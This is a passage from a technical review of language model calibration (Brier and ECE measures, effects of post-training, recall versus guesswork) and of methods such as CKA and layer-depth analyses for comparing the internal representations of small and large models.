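$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_m - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\mathrm{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

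where $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the overall accuracy. Lower Brier scores are better, so resolution counts in a model's favour.

| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

C is sharper than A but encodes no more knowledge. Lowering all of C's confidences to 0.6 would turn it into A. Rescaling A's confidences could not turn it into B, because A gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

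Another common measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. B scores 0.875, while A and C score 0.5, which is chance.

### When higher confidence implies more knowledge

If a model is calibrated on a set of questions, each group's confidence equals its accuracy, so the averages over the whole set are equal too:

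$$\overline{\mathrm{conf}} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\mathrm{conf}_m = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_m = \overline{\mathrm{acc}}$$

If two models are calibrated on the same questions, the one with higher average confidence also answers more of them correctly. For example, if a small model's average confidence on a thousand questions is 0.5 and a large model's is 0.8, the small model gets 50% right and the large one 80%.

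The argument fails on a hand-picked list of famous facts that both models get right. Because accuracy on the list is 100% by selection, a well-calibrated model that gives 0.6 to some of the answers will look underconfident, and a model that gives 1.0 to everything, true or false, will look perfectly calibrated. The list leaves out the errors needed to measure how often a model is right when its confidence is 0.6 or 0.9. The large model's extra confidence could reflect better knowledge, or its logits could just be larger by a constant factor.

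A better test would use many questions of the same kind, including ones that each model gets wrong. If the large model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with about 0.9 confidence, and the small model is right on 60% of those it gives with about 0.6, the large model's higher confidence reflects better knowledge. If the large model is right on only 60% of its 0.9 answers, its 0.9 corresponds to the same accuracy as the small model's 0.6, as with C and A.

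Calibration is measured over groups of questions, so a model may be calibrated on a mixture without being calibrated on each part. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered 2026 study of commercial models, found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Questions about famous capitals are among the easiest factual questions, so calibration on general trivia may be weak evidence of calibration on them.

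### Calibration in small and large models

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included worked examples.

The result depended on the format. Each prompt listed lettered options, and the model gave a probability for each letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Across tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model can be well calibrated on a task it does badly.

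In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) test models on 7,731 facts from Wikidata. For each fact, the model scores complete sentences that differ only in the answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". A softmax over these scores gives the confidence in the top answer. They repeat the test with five wordings, add up the confidence from the wordings that produce the chosen answer, and divide by five. If three wordings give "Budapest" at 0.9 and two give "Vienna", the averaged confidence in "Budapest" is 0.54.

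The table shows the calibration error for the smallest and largest model in each family. The measure is a variant of ECE in which every group contains the same number of predictions.

| Family | Sizes | One wording | Averaged over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M and 6.7B | 0.299 and 0.154 | 0.116 and 0.024 |
| Gemma | 2B and 7B | 0.113 and 0.077 | 0.032 and 0.042 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 270M and 12B | 0.395 and 0.193 | 0.125 and 0.053 |
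| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 1B and 8B | 0.170 and 0.086 | 0.036 and 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.8B and 9B | 0.247 and 0.114 | 0.083 and 0.034 |

With a single wording, the larger model is better calibrated in every family. Averaging over wordings removes much of the gap, and in Gemma and Llama 3 the smaller model is then slightly better calibrated. Much of the small models' overconfidence therefore seems to come from answers that change with the wording. Confidence here is also relative to a short list of candidates, 6.5 on average for most relations, so it can be high even if the model would rarely write any of them unprompted.

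### Why next-token training should calibrate meanings

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, so it isn't obvious that its confidence in a fact should be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose and test an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

The paper measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A second language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The first model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, its confidence is 0.7. The first model gets the question right if the largest group's answer is correct.

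The explanation has three steps.

**Miscalibration wastes loss.** Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its top meaning has a probability of 0.7. Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the correct text. If we change the top meaning's probability to $q$ and keep everything else in proportion, the part of the average loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

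The loss is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at $q = 0.6$. The model could therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on all such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss.

One assumption is that a pretrained model has already made any adjustment that is easy to learn. Earlier theory supports a weaker form of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models.

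**The adjustment has to be easy.** A model can change the probability of a meaning only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, and the first token may not reveal the meaning. Let $g(z_{\le i})$ be the probability that an answer starting with the tokens $z_{\le i}$ ends up with the top meaning. To multiply that meaning's odds by $c$, the model must give each next token a probability proportional to

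$$p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\left[1 + (c-1)\,g(z_{\le i})\right]$$

Lowering the probability of the top meaning from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $c \approx 0.64$. If the top meaning is Budapest, the first token "Budapest" gets a weight of 0.64 because it commits the answer to that meaning, and "Vienna" gets a weight of 1. "It's" leaves the probability of Budapest at 0.7 and gets a weight of 0.75. The model can compute these weights only if it has an estimate of $g$ at every step, including before the first token. This requires estimating how likely the model is to give a particular answer, not whether that answer is correct.

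This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with other objectives can break calibration, because the argument for calibration depends on the pretraining loss. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also break it, because the model often can't predict its final answer before reasoning.

#### The tests

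Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters.

Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The most informative comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which also trains on next-token prediction, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison points to preference training in particular, although Nakkiran and colleagues say more broadly, in the abstract of the ICLR version of their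 paper, that instruction-tuning procedures break calibration.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 20 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 30 give different wrong ones. The confidence is then 0.4, but the most common answer is correct. When that happens on almost every question, accuracy is far above confidence.

They also tested the mechanism. For five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The harder that distribution was to predict, the worse the calibration. Most of the poor results came from chain of thought, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model was also poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences. So very small models may sometimes not meet the condition the explanation depends on.

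Apart from that case, size made little difference. The study used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and found no correlation between it and calibration error in the base models that answered directly. This is consistent with the earlier findings because those came from different measures of confidence, based on option letters or scores for a fixed set of sentences.

For base models, this result is the best reason to treat higher confidence as evidence of better knowledge. But it concerns the probability that the final output has a given meaning. Even if the sampled answers are calibrated, a first-token probability or a lens reading from a middle layer may not be. The theory also assumes questions like those in the training data, and the study names TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, as a likely exception.

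### Post-training

Most people use post-trained models, whose confidence is harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

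| Model | Base: ECE | Instruction-tuned, in chat format: ECE | Instruction-tuned, in chat format: share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger one in each family has the lower calibration error. The last column suggests a simple reason. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, so its ECE falls whenever it gets more questions right, even if its confidence never moves. Both Gemma models are close to this limit. In Llama, ECE falls by a third between 8B and 70B, but it stays at slightly more than half the share of wrong answers. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but errors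 this large fit only a score for the top answer.)

Other studies find the same mechanism when models state their confidence in words or numbers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median stated confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, regardless of size. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that, after a form of distillation, confidence stayed near 1.0 in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

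The Brier score can mislead in the same way, because its uncertainty term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the larger commercial model in a generation consistently has the lower score, such as 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview against 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of the larger models' advantage must come from answering more questions correctly.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removes the effect of accuracy by using only questions from a hard exam benchmark on which three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters agreed, leaving each model with the same 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones. Larger models were more confident on these questions, but their Brier scores got worse with size. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and wrong answers that all three share may be unusually tempting. Still, this comparison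 comes closest to testing whether a larger model is more confident on the same items.

Resolution doesn't clearly improve with size either. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) asked five model configurations to judge their own answers. Accuracy rose with parameter count, but the confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well at every size.

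#### Why preferences cause overconfidence, and how to undo it

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would choose it 60% of the time. Preference training tends to make the model choose it almost always. On multiple-choice questions, the same effect makes the model put nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is correct.

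Some of the higher confidence is just a change of scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that, on three evaluations, a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. With two possible answers, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86.

However, one temperature may not suit every task. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on questions from the relevant field, which reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. Unlike adjusting the temperature, fine-tuning can also teach the model new facts.

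Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, show how far confidence can move while accuracy stays almost still. Their model states a confidence $p$ after its answer and receives a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If it is right with probability $a$, the expected reward is

$$a(2p - p^2) - (1-a)p^2 = 2ap - p^2$$

which is highest at $p = a$, so the best strategy is to state the true chance of being right. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 0.345 to 0.358. The Brier score fell to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 0.358 would score 0.230, so the trained confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones. Before training, the logit lens showed high confidence in the final layers for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, the late layers moved many of the wrong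 answers towards low confidence. A late change in confidence can thus be large and useful without reflecting any new factual knowledge.

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on whether the answer appears in its own turn or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in each position and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. This effect can easily influence comparisons between a base model and a chat model, or between two chat models with different formats.

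### Stability across wordings

A single high probability shows only that a model can produce a fact after one particular prompt. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a model's knowledge of a fact prompt-agnostic if the correct answer's probability exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ for every wording tested, and prompt-sensitive if it exceeds $\epsilon$ for only some of them.

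Suppose the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and one model gives "Budapest" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 after three wordings, while another gives 0.70 each time. The first model would rank higher on a test with only the first wording, even though its knowledge is less stable. The standard is still sensitive to scaling, because multiplying all of a model's logits by 1.5 can lift a probability of 0.45 above the threshold. Models therefore need to be calibrated before a common threshold makes sense.

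It is unclear whether larger models are more stable in this sense. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how confidence estimates respond to changes in language and found a mild improvement with size, but the trend was often inconsistent across models and methods of estimating confidence.

### Recall or guesswork

Rewording a question doesn't change its subject, so it can't show whether a model gives the same answer for every similar subject. A model that answered "Budapest" for any country in central Europe would pass every rewording of the Hungary prompt but fail when asked about Austria or Slovakia.

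Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, study this problem in GPT-2 XL and in Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. They separate three ways of completing a fact:

- In guesswork, the answer is of the right type but does not hold up when the wording changes. They count a prediction as stable if it is among the top three for at least five wordings.
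- In heuristic recall, the answer is stable but comes from a surface cue, such as a name that sounds Korean, a word shared by the subject and the answer, or a phrase like "was born in" that favours London whoever the subject is.
- In exact recall, the answer is stable and correct, none of the filters for surface cues applies, and the subject is popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have plausibly memorized the fact.

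The heuristic cases used invented people, whose birthplaces a model can't have memorized. All three models still gave thousands of answers about these people that stayed consistent across wordings. Consistency is therefore not enough to establish knowledge, even when the answer is correct, because a cue like a Swedish name often suggests the right answer.

The distinction also affects the evidence on where models recall facts. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, on which Meng and colleagues had based their conclusions. They judged that the model likely relied on heuristics for 510 of these facts and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorized, though the two groups may overlap. When they ran causal tracing separately on exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle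 MLP blocks at the subject's last token. In guesswork, late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. An equal mixture of the three kinds still showed the peak in the middle blocks, although two thirds of its examples were heuristics or guesswork.

A comparison of model sizes could have the same problem. If a small model guesses at facts that a large model recalls, the small model may seem to depend more on its last layers only because it is guessing. Checking that both models answer correctly does not rule this out, because a guess can be correct.

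The study does not measure how the balance changes with size. It found 580 exactly recalled facts for Llama 2 7B and 601 for 13B, but the method collects clear examples and does not classify every prediction. The filters also miss some cues, and the results vary with the probability of the prediction even within one category.

### Correct answers in other words

A model can also know a fact well and still give the answer's token a low probability. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model has to split probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" when both answer the same question, so they would not expect calibrated probabilities unless the model sees the options first. After "The capital of Hungary is", the model may also continue with "the city of Budapest", or with "located on the Danube", which is true but doesn't name the capital.

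We can separate the two effects by writing the token's probability as a product:

$$P(\text{Budapest}) = P(\text{names a city next}) \times P(\text{Budapest} \mid \text{names a city next})$$

In the following invented example, only the first factor differs between the models.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| "Budapest" | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Other cities | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Other continuations, such as "the" or "located" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
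| Share of "Budapest" among the cities | 90% | 90% |

The large model's probability for "Budapest" is almost twice as high, but both models give it nine times the probability they give other cities. The large model is better at predicting that a bare name will follow the prompt, as in a quiz. This skill isn't knowledge about Hungary. Differences in tokenization and in how much quiz-like text each model was trained on could produce the same gap.

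Nakkiran and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning, which recovers the probability that goes to other phrasings of the right answer. Continuations that don't answer the question still have to be handled separately. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) instead compares the likelihood of the same claim under a factual and a non-factual condition. An awkward or rare wording lowers both likelihoods, so much of its effect cancels. This method improved calibration substantially, but it separated true claims from false ones only about as well as its strongest competitor. In languages with little training data, every method tested separated them poorly.

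## Comparing the insides of different models

Lens readings, probe scores and sampled answers all compare models indirectly. A more direct comparison would measure how the vector for "The capital of Hungary is" differs between a small model and a large one. But vectors from two models don't share a coordinate system, so the result depends on which differences we choose to ignore.

### Why the vectors don't line up

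The residual stream vectors of different models usually differ in length. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses 1,536 numbers for each token and Qwen2.5-14B uses 5,120, so we can't subtract one vector from the other. Equal lengths wouldn't solve the problem, because each model's basis (the directions its numbers refer to) is arbitrary. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the vectors change but the output stays the same. The 700th number can therefore mean different things in two models that compute the same function.

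The length of a vector (its norm) isn't comparable across models either. The residual stream's norm grows as layers add to it, at different rates in different models. The final normalization then removes this growth, so a longer vector doesn't necessarily mean a more confident prediction.

Models also differ in vocabulary and layer count. With different vocabularies, two models can output lists of different lengths and may split the same prompt in different places. If one model has 28 layers and the other 48, the experimenter has to decide which layers to compare.

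### Comparing relations between prompts

Most methods avoid these problems by comparing how a set of prompts relate to one another within each model. Suppose we run the same $n$ prompts through both models and choose one layer in each. We store one model's vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other's as the rows of $Y$, then subtract each column's average.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair of prompts within each model and correlates the two sets of results:

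$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\left(s_{ij}^{X},\, s_{ij}^{Y}\right)$$

For example, one model might give similarities of 0.8 for Hungary and Austria, 0.4 for Austria and Japan, and 0.3 for Hungary and Japan. If the other gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation is 1, even though every similarity is 0.1 lower. RSA also doesn't compare the coordinates themselves. It can be misleading when the prompts fall into obvious groups. If half are in English and half in French, two models may score highly just because both separate the languages.

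Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a related measure for neural networks called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models' tables of similarities between prompts are proportional, and 0 if no dimension in one model correlates with any in the other. With only one dimension per model, CKA is the squared correlation. If one model places three prompts at −1, 0 and 1 and the other places them at −1, −1 and 2, CKA is 0.75.

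CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. The score depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most, so two models can have a high CKA even if only one encodes capitals, provided that information accounts for little of the variation.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and compares only which prompts are closest. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ prompts closest to prompt $i$ in one model, the overlap is

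$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k^{X}(i) \cap N_k^{Y}(i) \right|$$

A score of 0.4 with $k = 10$ means that the models share four of the ten neighbours on average. A difference in sharpness may not change this score at all, because a large model could separate its answers much more widely than a small one and still have the same neighbours.

A trained linear map predicts one model's vectors from the other's. Its score is the share of variance it explains:

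$$R^2 = 1 - \min_B \frac{\lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

The matrix $B$ can rotate, stretch and mix the dimensions of $Y$, so it can amplify a barely detectable signal for a fact in $Y$ until it matches a strong one in $X$, which hides the difference in sharpness. The score also depends on which model predicts the other. Like a probe, a map with enough dimensions can fit unrelated data perfectly, so the test has to use prompts that were not used to fit the map.

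None of these four measures includes the unembedding matrix, so multiplying that matrix by 1.5 would make every prediction sharper without changing any of the scores. The measures can show whether two models organize facts in similar ways, but not which model's predictions are sharper.

### Why larger models can look more alike

Some scores also rise with model size by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes, width and depth, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

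Wider vectors give unrelated representations more ways to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after shuffling the prompts of one model, so that a prompt about Hungary may be paired with one about chess:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the representations' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions their variance is spread across. With 1,024 prompts, the average is 0.10 if both effective dimensions are 100 and 0.39 if both are 400. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

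Depth matters because many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 28-layer and a 48-layer model have 1,344. Searching more pairs raises the best match expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled prompts, including the search for the best layers. They take a threshold $\tau$ that chance scores exceed about 5% of the time and rescale the observed score $s$:

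$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

In an invented example, a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large models no longer look more alike than the small ones.

### Do larger models converge?

This correction affects a well-known claim about scale. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data or from images instead of text. As evidence, they ran vision models on images and language models on the matching captions, and found that the two kinds of model had more similar representations as the language models improved.

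Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance was 0.86 without the correction and 0.45 with it, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Larger models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

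Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the trend. The threshold for the best-matching layers is set by the layer pair with the highest chance score, and it can rise faster with model size than the measured score does. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. In Pythia, the correlation changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared a fixed layer instead of searching for the best one, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence in distances remains an open question.

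Even at a fixed layer, a routine choice in preparing the data can reverse the apparent effect of model size. For BLOOMZ models at mid-depth, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when the vectors' extreme values were clipped before rescaling. With rescaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

The overlap score also depends on the number of inputs. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell even faster, so the observed overlap rose from about 2 times chance to 14 times. Raw overlaps are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of prompts.

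Researchers disagree about what the agreement between models means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement on relations between inputs from agreement on distances. It uses spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest total length of links, to argue that relations converge globally as well as locally. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees join nearest neighbours, so this evidence largely repeats the local result. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that correlated activity alone doesn't show that two models represent the same thing.

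The hypothesis could be right even if larger models don't encode facts more sharply. Two large models could represent the same countries as similar while giving "Budapest" very different probabilities. Most of these tests also compare vision models with language models, rather than small language models with large ones.

### Similar layers at similar depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and measured nearest-neighbour overlap for every pair of layers, using only the last token of each text. For all pairs of models, layers at corresponding depths tended to overlap more than other layers did.

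In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours of an article about ice climbing. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but none of the neighbours at Llama's layer 10 appeared at its layer 30. This suggests that the two models pass through similar stages.

The correspondence in depth isn't exact. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as stretched and squeezed to fit each model. Superficial features can also produce the agreement. At the earlier layers, many of the texts that both models placed near the climbing article ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Similar neighbours at similar depths therefore don't show that two models recall the same facts there.

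### What extra layers do

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. They studied Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of their measurements used ten grade-school math problems.

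#### The drop after the midpoint

They first measured how much each layer adds relative to what is already in the residual stream:

$$r_{\ell} = \frac{\lVert a^{\ell} + m^{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert x^{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

If a layer's output is at a right angle to the existing vector and half as long (a ratio of 0.5), adding it turns the vector by 27 degrees. A ratio of 0.1 turns it by 6 degrees. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models also had a sharp drop near the middle. The 8B, 70B and 405B models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so the drop occurs at a similar relative depth despite a fifty-fold difference in parameters.

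Some decline is expected because each layer adds to a vector that has already grown, but the drop is abrupt, which suggests that the layers also change function. Many layers before the midpoint partly cancelled what was in the residual stream, while later layers mostly strengthened it.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had relatively little effect on what later layers added, but it could change the next-token prediction as much as skipping an early layer. They also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few layers near the top. If the layers in the second half computed intermediate results for later use, skipping them should have affected the later tokens.

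Logit lens predictions also started to approach the final output about halfway through the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probability distribution for the next token.

The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. Their later layers contributed more than Llama's did, and the 32B model used all its layers, though the early ones mattered less than the late ones. It seemed to start combining information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. A larger model can therefore use its depth differently, even from smaller models in its own family.

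#### Multihop questions

If models used extra depth to combine facts, questions with more steps should depend on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, which contains questions that chain several facts together, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. They summarized how deep the important layers were with a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, e_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} e_{\ell}}$$

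where $e_{\ell}$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on the processing of later tokens. If layers 10 and 20 had equal effects and no other layer mattered, the score would be 15. With 20 examples at each level, the score didn't rise with either the number of steps or the difficulty.

Another test replaced the vector at one token and layer with an uninformative average. In arithmetic problems, the model needed all the input tokens until about the middle of the network, and there was no sign that it handled later steps in later layers. The results for two-step factual questions were less clear, but the second half of the network still showed little sign of further computation.

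These tests don't rule out that models combine facts, as the model in the Dallas example from *MicroLens* did. A model could combine two facts within a fixed range of layers without changing the depth score.

#### Mapping a shallow model onto a deeper one

The most direct test of depth used Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 48. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and measured its relative error:

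$$\frac{\lVert x_{\mathrm{large}}^{\ell} - f_{\ell m}(x_{\mathrm{small}}^{m}) \rVert}{\lVert x_{\mathrm{large}}^{\ell} \rVert}$$

The best matches were between layers at roughly the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. If it had instead finished the small model's computation by layer 28 and then done something new, its last 20 layers should have been hard to predict.

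This supports a stable relative depth, but only for one pair of models. Even the best match can be poor. A linear map from 1,536 dimensions can reach at most 1,536 of the large model's 5,120 dimensions, so the large model could encode facts that the map misses. The overall error could still be small if those facts account for little of the large model's vector.

If extra layers make finer adjustments, a large model's late rise in confidence should be spread over more layers, with a smaller change in each. For example, if the log-odds of "Budapest" rise by 3 over the last quarter of both models, the average rise per layer is 0.43 over 7 layers in the small model and 0.25 over 12 layers in the large one. The large model would have a sharper late rise only if its total rise were larger than the small model's. None of the experiments measures that total for factual prompts.

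Extra depth may still be useful. Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored better on standard benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The finer adjustments could improve the final probabilities, or depth could help in ways that these tests didn't detect.

### Model family and the location of recall

Models with similar stages can use different components to recall a fact. Choe and colleagues found that most GPT models rely on early MLP blocks, while most Qwen models rely on early attention. The Qwen pattern appeared in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost the same size, showed opposite patterns. A model's family can therefore matter at least as much as its size.

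The way models split names into tokens doesn't seem to explain the difference between families. Choe and colleagues built 100 prompts about single-token subjects and reworded them until all the models gave the same answer, but the difference remained. The size of the MLP blocks, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size didn't explain it consistently either.

Results from three DeepSeek models suggest that the original pretraining has a lasting effect. DeepSeek made these models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The Llama version still relied on early MLP blocks, while the 14B Qwen version used both early attention and early MLP blocks. The results for the 7B Qwen version were inconsistent.

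Families have exceptions too, such as GPT-2 Large, which also relied on early attention. The evidence for the Qwen pattern is mixed. Severing the most important attention layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer.

### What else changes with size

A comparison between a small and a large model can mistake several other differences for an effect of size:

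- The large model may have trained on more text or on better text. It could give "Budapest" a higher probability because it saw the fact more often.
- Depth and width usually grow together, so a difference could come from either. Some models are useful exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both have 28 layers.
- Different tokenizers can split the same answer differently.
- Post-training can change confidence without changing where recall takes place. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct showed nearly the same contrast between its two halves as the base model did, but instruction tuning had a large effect on the lens readings in Gao's pilot.
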